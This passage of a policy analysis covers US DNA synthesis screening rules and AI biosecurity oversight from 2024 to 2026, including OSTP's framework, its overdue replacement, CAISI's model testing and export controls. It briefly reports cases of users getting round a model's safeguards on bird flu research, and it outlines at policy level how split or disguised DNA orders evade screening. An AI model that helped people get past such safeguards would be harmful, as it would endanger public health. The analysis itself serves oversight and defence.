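Even the second stage would have required a supplier to compare only the orders a customer placed with it, so someone who bought one piece from each of several companies could still have avoided detection. OSTP acknowledged this problem in the section on record keeping, noting that stored records might help identify such attempts and that industry-wide cooperation might be required later.

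In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed pooling information through a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other companies. In April 2024 members of Congress asked for a secure industry database of orders that had raised alarms, in a letter published by the Office of Julia Brownley (2024), a Democratic representative from California. The framework, which OSTP issued shortly afterward, did not create one. Any such system has to overcome suppliers' reluctance to reveal their customers and designs to competitors.

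A test published in May 2024 suggested how much existing screening could miss. Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered DNA fragments from 38 companies, and 36 were willing to supply them. The fragments were not identical to any regulated pathogen's DNA, but a laboratory could use them to reconstruct the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus with fairly simple steps. The IGSC called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and said that its members had screened the sequences and the customer correctly. This is a fair objection to using the result to measure what a stranger could buy, but the concern about disguised or divided sequences remains, because a supplier may never recognise them as a reason to question the customer.

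### Buyers without federal money

Laboratories without federal funding could still buy from suppliers that did not screen. It was unclear how the condition applied to laboratories with both federal and private money, but the Johns Hopkins FAQ advised them to use only suppliers that had made the declaration, whichever funds they were spending.

The size of the gap is hard to judge. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimates that 75% of life sciences research is federally funded. Other sources apply roughly the same share instead to American buyers of synthetic DNA or to research on human pathogens. None of these figures measures DNA orders, and pharmaceutical companies are among the largest buyers. The share of orders outside the condition could therefore have been well above or below a quarter.

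An attacker would also have a reason to buy from a company the framework did not cover. Johns Hopkins notes that some companies skip screening to save money, which gives them an advantage over competitors that pay for it. The framework reduced that advantage by making screening a condition of selling to federally funded laboratories, but a company with enough private customers could forgo those sales and still not screen.

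### The case for a funding condition

Supporters of the framework could argue that it used the strongest tool available without a new law. HHS had already tried voluntary guidance, and only Congress could impose a general duty on private companies. A funding condition could reach a large part of the market within a year of the framework's publication. Johns Hopkins called the framework a significant step forward while urging Congress to go further. California had also set a precedent with a 2022 law requiring the California State University system to develop guidance for buying from suppliers with safeguards against misuse.

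The condition could influence companies that American regulators would struggle to reach directly, because a supplier in China or Europe that wanted federally funded American customers had to make the same declaration as a domestic one. Mehta and Hopkins argue that such market pressure can spread screening internationally without a treaty. They contrast the American condition with Britain's October 2024 guidance, which is similar in scope but has no comparable means of enforcement.

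This is a good defence of working through research funding, and it explains why the framework did not cover private buyers, but not why it lacked outside checks. Agencies could have required evidence from an independent test as a condition of funding, as they did with a signed declaration, without any new power over suppliers.

The better argument for relying on declarations in 2024 is that there was not yet an agreed way to test suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening mandates without validated measurements can become paperwork exercises, and that requiring third-party screening too early could constrict the market. On that view, self-declaration was a reasonable temporary arrangement while NIST developed its tests. However, the framework set no date for replacing self-declaration with independent verification, although it did set one for screening shorter sequences and widening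 the definition of dangerous ones.

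## What happened to the screening rule between May 2025 and November 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the 2024 framework on 5 May 2025, soon after its funding condition took effect. OSTP had until early August to write the new version, but the White House did not issue it until 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, kept applying the old framework. Researchers funded by some other agencies had much less guidance.

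### What the research order required

The White House's 2025 research order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, mainly concerns gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Section 4(b), on DNA screening, gave the director of OSTP, working with the national security adviser and the relevant agencies, 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to "revise or replace" the 2024 framework. OSTP then had to review the new version at least every four years.

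The new framework had to take "a commonsense approach" and encourage suppliers to adopt comprehensive, scalable and verifiable screening. Biden had used the same three adjectives in the 2023 AI order, as the Department of Energy noted in its letter to grants officers. The framework OSTP wrote in response to that order relied on unverified declarations, so repeating the word "verifiable" did not guarantee that the new framework would require verification.

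The bigger change was in enforcement. Section 4(b) required the new framework to include the penalties in section 7, which directed agencies to add four terms to every life sciences grant and contract. In one, the recipient agrees that complying with the order is "material" to the government's decision to pay, which is the language of the False Claims Act, the law that lets the government sue people who obtain federal money through false claims. Another lets an agency treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. A third allows agencies to cut off funding immediately and bar the violator from federal life sciences grants for up to five years. The fourth concerns risky research abroad.

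These penalties apply to researchers and their institutions, not to suppliers. A university could lose its grants for buying from an ineligible company but cannot easily tell whether a company's screening works, so independent checks on suppliers became more important.

Section 5 extended the task to research without federal funding. OSTP had 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop a strategy that included DNA screening in privately funded settings. If the government lacked the necessary powers, officials had to draft legislation and send it to the president. The public would not necessarily learn of such a draft. In a letter of 24 June 2026, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, was still asking OSTP what additional authority it needed from Congress.

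### Whether the old framework still applied

The research order only required OSTP to write a new version of the 2024 framework. Some accounts say it rescinded the old one, but the Johns Hopkins FAQ notes that it did not explicitly do so. The order also gave researchers no instructions for the period before the new version was ready. For gain-of-function research, by contrast, Trump told OSTP to write guidance on suspending federally funded work until a new policy was ready.

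NIH also treated gene synthesis screening and high-risk pathogen research differently. On 7 May 2025 it withdrew its notice on a separate 2024 policy for overseeing the pathogen research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The service found that no other agency had told grantees by 9 May how it would carry out the order.

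NIH kept its notice on DNA purchases. On 25 March 2026, more than ten months after the research order, NIH (2026) announced revised standard terms for all its grants and cooperative agreements. The NIH summary of changes lists the purchasing rule as a new section based on the earlier notice. Under that section, in NIH's *Public Health Security*, recipients may use NIH funds to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from sources that adhere to the 2024 framework "or successor frameworks". They must document their purchases and show NIH the records on request.

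NIH grantees were therefore bound by the rule throughout. The rule restricted only NIH money, so a laboratory could still use private funds to buy from a company that did not screen. Because the rule referred to successors, it would carry over to OSTP's new version without being rewritten. The summary of changes does not mention the research order's penalties, although NIH could have added them to individual awards.

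The Department of Energy's November 2024 letter was to remain in effect "until superseded or canceled" and was still on the department's website in March 2026. Its award term names only the 2024 framework and does not provide for a successor.

The letter also required grants officers to extend the rule to pieces of 50 nucleotides or more by 13 October 2026, the date of the framework's second stage. Neither the letter nor the research order cancelled that date. The stricter stage therefore formally began 23 days before the White House issued its replacement, though agencies probably did little to enforce it in that time.

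Other agencies' positions are harder to establish. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Research Support Agreement General Provisions* include an article on synthesis screening and are dated 26 October 2024, the original deadline for agencies to act. In June 2026, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security still advised in *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* that researchers funded by the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and several other agencies would "likely" have to check their suppliers. Researchers had to read the terms of their awards to know for certain.

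Two parts of HHS added to the uncertainty. NIH was applying the old framework, while ASPR had a notice on its website saying that agencies would revise or replace it. The notice was still there in September 2026. The two positions were compatible, since a rule can remain in force until its replacement is ready, but someone who saw only the notice could reasonably have decided to wait. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that some organisations paused implementation until they heard more.

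At least some suppliers stood by their declarations. Eurofins Genomics still had one on its website in September 2025, after the deadline for the new framework. Molecular Assemblies promised in its *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* to update its statement if the framework changed. Suppliers still had a commercial reason to keep their declarations. Two companies cannot represent the whole market, but IGSC members were also committed to screening under their own protocol.

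Benchtop synthesizers, which did not need built-in screening until October 2026, had weaker safeguards. The Arms Control Association considers export controls the only rules that authorities applied consistently to these machines. Those controls cover equipment that can make DNA longer than 1,500 base pairs, but newer enzymatic machines make pieces of up to 120, according to the association's figures. Export controls also do not apply to sales within the United States.

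### The advice OSTP received

Outside groups sent OSTP detailed proposals before the August 2025 deadline. They agreed that a supplier's signature was not enough, but differed over how much the government could verify at once.

Mackelprang (2025) wrote *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* for EBRC, which had run NIST's workshops on the 2024 framework. Mackelprang argued that the government could judge suppliers only on duties it had clearly defined and could measure, which in June 2025 meant sequence screening alone. An outside assessor would send each supplier a set of test sequences and grade its answers for accuracy and recall, the share of dangerous sequences it caught. NIST's test set was ready, industry generally supported the pass mark, and the first outside tests were due within weeks. Mackelprang wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that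 had passed such a test, starting in January 2026, or April if necessary.

For the other duties, such as customer screening and record keeping, Mackelprang would have kept signed declarations for now. Suppliers disagreed about which orders to report to the authorities, and legitimate customers' paperwork varied so much that it was hard to standardize. With enough money and attention, a test of customer screening would take 12 to 18 months to develop.

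EBRC also considered audits and test orders, which would be more thorough. An audit could cover all of a supplier's duties, but the supplier would have to open its private records, and the auditor would depend on their accuracy. Assessors could place test orders under various customer identities to see how a supplier behaved in practice. Some of those orders might be reported to the FBI, so participants would need assurances from the bureau beforehand. EBRC was already running an exercise of this kind.

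*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and dated 9 July, urged OSTP to go further. It proposed that accredited private assessors compete to audit suppliers and place test orders. Suppliers would have to screen pieces as short as 50 nucleotides by 13 October 2025, a year earlier than planned. By October 2026, makers of benchtop synthesizers would have to equip their machines to send records of what they produced to a monitoring system.

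Weathers also proposed a database to detect customers who split a dangerous order between suppliers. Only federal agencies, or an organisation acting for them, would see the combined orders, and encryption or similar methods would keep suppliers from learning about one another's customers.

The two groups also differed on what counts as a dangerous sequence. For bacteria and fungi, Mackelprang wanted to include only genes that experiments had shown to directly cause or increase disease, and wanted OSTP to then move beyond lists of regulated organisms within 18 months. Weathers wanted the new framework itself to start work on a definition based on what a gene does, one that would cover AI-designed sequences with little resemblance to known threats.

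EBRC's plan was easier to carry out by the deadline because it relied on an existing test. Weathers's plan would have closed more gaps, but suppliers would have had about ten weeks between the framework's due date and the 50-nucleotide requirement.

Weathers read the research order as covering all of an institution's DNA purchases, partly because the order could hold employers responsible for their researchers' violations. NIH's 2026 terms were narrower. Weathers also urged Congress to write the funding condition into law so it would not change with each administration.

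### What the AI Action Plan promised

In July 2025, shortly before the framework was due, the administration published America's AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, which Melissa Hopkins wrote for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains the plan's two commitments on DNA screening.

The first commitment would require every institution that received federal money for scientific research to use suppliers with robust sequence screening and customer checks. The government would enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The commitment was broader than section 4(b) of the research order, which applied to agencies that fund life sciences.

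The second commitment was for OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data and identify "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers". Hopkins interpreted this as aimed at split orders. Like Weathers, Hopkins thought an independent body should hold the data, so that suppliers could not inspect one another's orders. Congress would probably have to pay for it.

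Neither commitment had produced a public result by August 2026. OSTP had not issued the enforceable rule, and the Energy Department's terms still accepted suppliers' declarations. There is less evidence on data sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (16 July 2026) describes NIST's work with industry on screening standards but does not mention a system for sharing customer data. The briefing is short, so officials may have held discussions that it leaves out.

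### Why the new framework was late

The August 2025 deadline passed without a new framework, according to the Arms Control Association. In June 2026 Ossoff wrote that it was still unclear, more than 400 days after the research order, whether a new framework existed, and asked OSTP to answer by 17 July. On 16 July the Congressional Research Service reported that it had been unable to find out. None of these sources gives an official reason for the delay, so the explanations below are inferences.

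Technical difficulty is the explanation for the delay with the most direct support. If most of a supplier's duties had no measurable standard in June 2025, as Mackelprang reported, OSTP could not have written a fully verifiable framework by August. Mackelprang allowed 12 to 18 months for a test of customer screening, a period that would have ended between June and December 2026, which fits the publication date. But EBRC had shown OSTP how to begin with sequence screening and add the rest later, so technical difficulty can explain why a complete framework took so long but not why OSTP published nothing in the meantime.

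The administration may also have needed time because it wanted a stronger rule. It had shown that it wanted one by including penalties in the research order and rejecting voluntary attestation in the AI Action Plan. An enforceable scheme needs tests, assessors and a way to handle suppliers that fail, which take longer to arrange than a revised declaration form. No available evidence shows that this work caused the delay.

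A third possibility is that OSTP had too few people for the job after cuts to White House biosecurity staff. The research order also required a new policy on high-risk pathogen research by 2 September 2025, but the White House did not release it until July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's November update. The difficulty of testing DNA suppliers does not explain that delay of about ten months. A staff shortage could explain both delays, as could a lack of interest from senior officials.

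Partisan opposition to screening is a less likely cause. Trump had kept Biden's funding condition and ordered tougher enforcement, and five Republicans and five Democrats signed the 2024 congressional letter led by Julia Brownley, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

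## What the August 2026 biosecurity effort contained

The replacement for the 2024 framework was a year overdue when The Washington Post reported on the White House's August 2026 effort to rebuild its biosecurity work. The article describes several separate activities but mentions no executive order, budget or official covering them all, so the effort was less unified than the headline suggested. Parts of it had begun before August, and the White House cited disease outbreaks, not AI, as the reason for reopening its pandemic office.

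| Activity | Status on 17 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Briefings between OpenAI, the White House and agencies | Under way, according to an unnamed person familiar with them |
| Initiative involving the White House cyber office and a senior HHS official | Only reported |
| Reopened pandemic office | Decided, with a director since early July |
| Pentagon work on AI for biodefence | Under way |
| Policy on high-risk life sciences research | Decided on 20 July, with agencies' guidance still to come |
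| Replacement for the 2024 framework | Under way, and issued on 5 November |

### The activities the Post described

When Trump returned to office, his advisers focused on removing obstacles to AI development. According to the Post, this approach changed in spring 2026, when new models proved able to hack into computer networks and officials began to favour government checks on models before their release. The administration then showed signs of interest in biological risks.

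OpenAI had recently held a string of briefings on those risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. In July 2025 it had already hosted more than 50 government experts in San Francisco to discuss using its systems for biological defence, and it was aiming to give officials access to Rosalind, a version of its GPT model made for that purpose. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the administration had given the issue more priority as AI improved. The article reports no decision from the briefings.

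The initiative with the cyber office is the least certain item. Politico had reported it earlier in August, and the Post describes it in one sentence, without naming the HHS official or explaining what the initiative would do. The cyber office had a recent model to copy. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), its director, Sean Cairncross, described a new group in July through which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software flaws. A similar group for biology could let AI companies warn health officials about dangerous capabilities, but that is a guess based on the offices involved. The Congressional Research Service's briefing on AI and biosecurity, updated on 16 November, does not mention the initiative, so the initiative had probably produced little in public by then.

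The White House had made a firmer decision about the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Congress created the office in 2022 after the mistakes of the Covid-19 response, according to Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*. It had stood empty since mid-2025, when Gerald Parker, the Trump administration's choice to lead it, resigned. In early July 2026 the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. The Jerusalem Post, retelling the Washington Post article, places the reopening in the spring, but that was when the Ebola outbreak in central Africa was spreading.

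Brenner was the office's only official. Its staff had peaked at 15 in 2024 by NOTUS's count, or about 20 by CNN's. A former White House official said nobody could run it "as an army of one". The National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, also brought back Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, as its director of bioresponse. Two former health officials considered both women well qualified. A White House spokesperson said Brenner was on loan from HHS to help with several current outbreaks, and that three White House councils shared the work of pandemic preparedness. The White House did not present the appointments as a response to AI, though they would help in responding to an engineered pathogen as well as a natural one.

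A former health official who had led Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to develop a coronavirus vaccine quickly, was working at the Pentagon on ways to use AI against future pandemics and to deter biological warfare. Part of this work was analysing billions of small changes to antibodies to find responses to new forms of the coronavirus. The work used AI to produce defences faster, but did nothing to stop someone from obtaining a pathogen.

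### What the administration had cut

By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biosecurity, three former officials told the Post. The team coordinated the many agencies that deal with biological hazards and advised senior officials on science. It shrank quickly after Trump returned to office, and the former officials said that at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

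A small, changing group filled in, including a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation RAND, two CIA employees with little experience in the field and an Air Force doctor who had advised the White House medical office. The administration also closed a National Security Council unit for health security and broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats.

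These accounts come mostly from anonymous former officials, some of whom had worked for Biden and may have disliked seeing their programmes dismantled. But the White House did not dispute the accounts, and its spokesman did not answer the Post's questions about staffing. Paul Friedrichs, the retired Air Force general who ran the pandemic office under Biden, said on the record that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared.

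Part of the reorganisation can be defended. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, a response to the Post article, points out that presidents have divided this work differently since the influenza pandemic of 1918. Trump moved pandemic preparedness from a separate office into the NSC, which already handled other biological defence. In the think tank's view, the new structure could have worked well, but the administration also cut its staff. The think tank recommended putting the national security adviser in charge of biodefence and hiring more NSC staff.

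The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" in senior White House interest over nearly 30 years and six administrations. The shift in 2025 was faster than earlier ones. A scientist who had served under both Trump and Biden told the Post that every change of administration interrupts some work, but that this one was especially disruptive to biosecurity.

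### Spending plans

The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security think tank, concluded that the funding in the administration's latest budget request did not match its statements on biosecurity. In a separate analysis, the council found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration was proposing further cuts. It also complained that reorganisations had made the budget harder to follow.

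ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* requests $3.3 billion for HHS's preparedness office, $355 million (about a tenth) less than in 2026. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that the administration proposed cutting HHS as a whole by 12.5% and NIH by $5 billion, to $41 billion.

The totals for HHS and NIH include much work unrelated to biological attack, and AABB, an association for blood banks and related therapies, thought Congress was unlikely to adopt the budget request as written. The administration published the request in April, four months before the Post's article. It shows that officials were not planning a larger preparedness budget that spring, but it doesn't show what they were prepared to spend once their concern about AI had grown.

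### What the article and the official said about the two Biden measures

The Post accurately reported that the administration had revoked the 2023 AI order and "cast doubt" on the 2024 framework, which Trump had told officials to revise. The framework bound grantees, not companies, so the Post's description of it as "designed to require companies to screen" their buyers is easy to misread. The Jerusalem Post's retelling says the policy "required companies" to screen. It also says that "no new order" had appeared, but the overdue document was a new framework, not an order.

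A White House official told the Post that the administration was working to strengthen the Biden-era screening framework. The official called the framework inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people who had worked on it, and cited the AI Action Plan as evidence of more than a year of policy work. The article reports no plan to restore the AI order.

The official's point about technical limits was reasonable, given the framework's unverified declarations and imprecise matching rule. In July, a former government official gave NOTUS a different explanation for the delay, saying that the policies due under the 2025 research order were unfinished because the people working on them at the NSC and OSTP "keep turning over". Though it comes from a single anonymous source, this account is the most direct support for the idea that the staff cuts delayed the screening rule.

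### The July policy on high-risk research

OSTP approved one of the overdue policies, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July, and HHS announced it on 28 July. The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and for some research abroad.

An experiment falls under the first ban if it passes two tests. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

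- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The experiment must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as serious losses to farming or an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. An independent body reviews any project that might meet this definition and advises the agency before any money is awarded.

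Agencies cannot fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or research by listed institutions and individuals elsewhere outside the United States. For other foreign projects, they must judge whether local safety oversight is adequate.

Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. HHS said the change replaced weak oversight with enforceable safeguards, while some scientists told the Post that the new policy was vague and could impede legitimate research. Both could be right, because a test based on consequences can catch a dangerous experiment on an unlisted microbe, but careful reviewers may disagree about whether the consequences would be significant.

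Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definitions, and their institutions must certify the answers. The review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Violations carry the funding penalties set out in the 2025 research order. The 2024 framework involved considerably less checking of suppliers' declarations.

The policy did not take full effect at once. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage gives them until January 2027 to issue the guidance. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the pause NIH had imposed on potentially dangerous projects in June 2025 stayed in force in the meantime. By 25 September, the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, was covering researchers' reactions to new guidance.

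The AI provision distinguishes designing an organism from making it. If a federally funded team uses an AI model to design a virus that spreads more easily between mammals, the policy does not prohibit the design work or the development of the software unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. If the team then proposes to build the virus, the ban applies as it would to a virus designed without AI. OSTP must also convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration chose this monitoring over a ban on funding biological research that uses AI.

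A team could still complete a dangerous design while complying with the policy, and someone else could try to build it without federal money. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report such work even when they pay for it privately, but the policy only "strongly encourages" other institutions to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require Congress to act.

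DNA screening could catch that second person, which is why the July policy could not substitute for the missing framework. The policy governs which experiments the government funds, while screening governs the sale of genetic material. A laboratory ordering a harmless gene has no reason to seek a gain-of-function review, but the screening rules still require it to use an eligible supplier. And a virologist can make a virus more transmissible by passing it repeatedly through animals, without ordering any synthetic DNA. The two policies are easy to confuse because both stem from the 2025 research order and both had a 2024 predecessor. The July policy replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens but left the 2024 screening framework unchanged.

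### How well founded the fear was

AI developers' assessments contributed to the concern. OpenAI's researchers concluded in summer 2025 that the company was close to "high" capability in biology, a level at which its models would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, it treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in capability.

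A model can do well on biology questions without helping a beginner in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues measured laboratory performance directly in a randomized trial, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet on laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

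The trial is good evidence that chatbots from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It cannot rule out a modest benefit, because few people in either group finished. It also did not test trained biologists, who might make better use of the same advice. Most importantly, the models were about a year older than GPT-5.6 and Mythos, the systems that worried officials by August 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with those systems.

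Evidence about specialised design tools is more worrying in one respect, because it shows that at least some AI designs for whole viruses work. The Congressional Research Service cautions that AI-generated biological designs may not work and that someone has to make and test them to find out. In August 2026, Science published an experiment in which researchers successfully used AI to engineer new viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the experiment did not produce a weapon.

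There is also some evidence of misuse. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in September and banned the accounts. In one case, a researcher was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. The Congressional Research Service adds that the users had got around the company's safeguards, but that Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not say they meant harm. The cases show that determined users can get past a model's protections, but provide much less evidence about whether AI gave anyone an ability they would otherwise have lacked.

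Several specialists thought there was still time to prepare. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, says in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", although AI agents may be lowering the expertise required. Guerra worries more about open biological tools and data than about those that drug companies keep private. The RAND report recommends nine measures, including controls on materials and better public health preparation, which could deter an attacker by making an attack less likely to succeed.

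Panjabi also thinks the physical barriers to making a pathogen still hold, and wants governments to agree in advance what action each sign of weakening should lead to. One sign would be a person without advanced training using AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. Another would be a DNA supplier or automated laboratory receiving an order for an AI-generated sequence of concern, which officials would be unlikely to hear about unless the supplier or laboratory screened its orders.

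## Which federal checks on AI models replaced those of the 2023 order

AI companies' duty to report the results of their own safety tests ended with the 2023 AI order, so White House officials who worried about AI and biology in 2026 had no general right to see those results. Since the order ended, the government has tested models under voluntary agreements and set up a voluntary framework for seeing them before release. It has also used export controls once, against Anthropic, and asked OpenAI to limit a release.

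Only the export controls were legally binding, and the reported concern behind them was foreign military intelligence. No current federal check has a published trigger based on biological risk.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, is the government's main contact for AI developers on testing. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

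The agreements are voluntary, and NIST's announcement gives no size or capability at which a model must be tested. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. This matters for biology because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still answer it if a user gets around the refusal, and testers need to know what that user could learn. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings.

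NIST's announcement mentions national security but not biology. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present role in June 2025, he listed biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it should focus on. Biological testing is therefore part of CAISI's job, although NIST has not said how many of the 40 evaluations included it.

A company that refuses to sign an agreement faces no stated penalty. CAISI can still test models that anyone can download, and it has published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

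That kind of publication stopped in June 2026, when administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI resume. He argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

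*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reported that in November CAISI still wasn't publishing its research. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST in charge. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would politicise findings on subjects such as bioweapons, while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

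CAISI still works on testing methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the improvement in what people can do with an AI model's help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the draft and sets a deadline of 22 February 2027 for comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", and CAISI's official name has changed to match.) In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, its first benchmark produced in partnership with the centre. DualChem tests for risks in chemistry, not biology, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

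### The AI Action Plan's call for biological testing

The July 2025 AI Action Plan is more explicit about biology than anything the administration has since published on testing AI models. It warns that the most powerful systems may create new national security risks, including in the development of biological weapons. It recommends that CAISI work with developers and with agencies that have expertise in such weapons to evaluate the systems and keep the tests up to date. It also recommends that the government recruit leading AI researchers to carry out the tests.

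The plan's recommendations place no duty on companies and set no penalty for refusing. Their effect on developers depends on CAISI's agreements, which NIST says it renegotiated partly to reflect the plan. The testing the plan called for is therefore taking place to some extent. The recruitment goal has fared worse, since people have left CAISI and it has no permanent director.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

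In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

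The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and, if so, give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public might wait longer than that. The government would also help choose the partners.

The order does not mention biology. Its text would not cover a model that gave excellent help with virus experiments but was poor at hacking.

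The framework itself may be broader. The White House said it had met the August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on it said that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks" was clearly defined. Officials could therefore treat biological capability as a national security risk, but nothing made public requires them to.

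Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed access logs.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Any voluntary American scheme would have this practical limit, but it means the framework leaves out the models that OpenAI said in July lacked OpenAI's own biological safeguards.

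A company can legally decline to take part. The order does not invoke a statute, and the administration could not lawfully have required permits without one, according to an article in Just Security. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agrees that officials cannot force companies to hand over their models, but mentions the Defense Production Act as a possible exception. Biden used that law to demand reports, and Trump could use it again without waiting for Congress, although demanding a model would be a bigger step than demanding information about one.

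For now, companies' incentive to cooperate is informal. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on them wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Ten days after signing the order, the administration gave them a stronger reason.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The letter covered two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them.

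The letter did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but Anthropic withdrew both from public use, probably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign.

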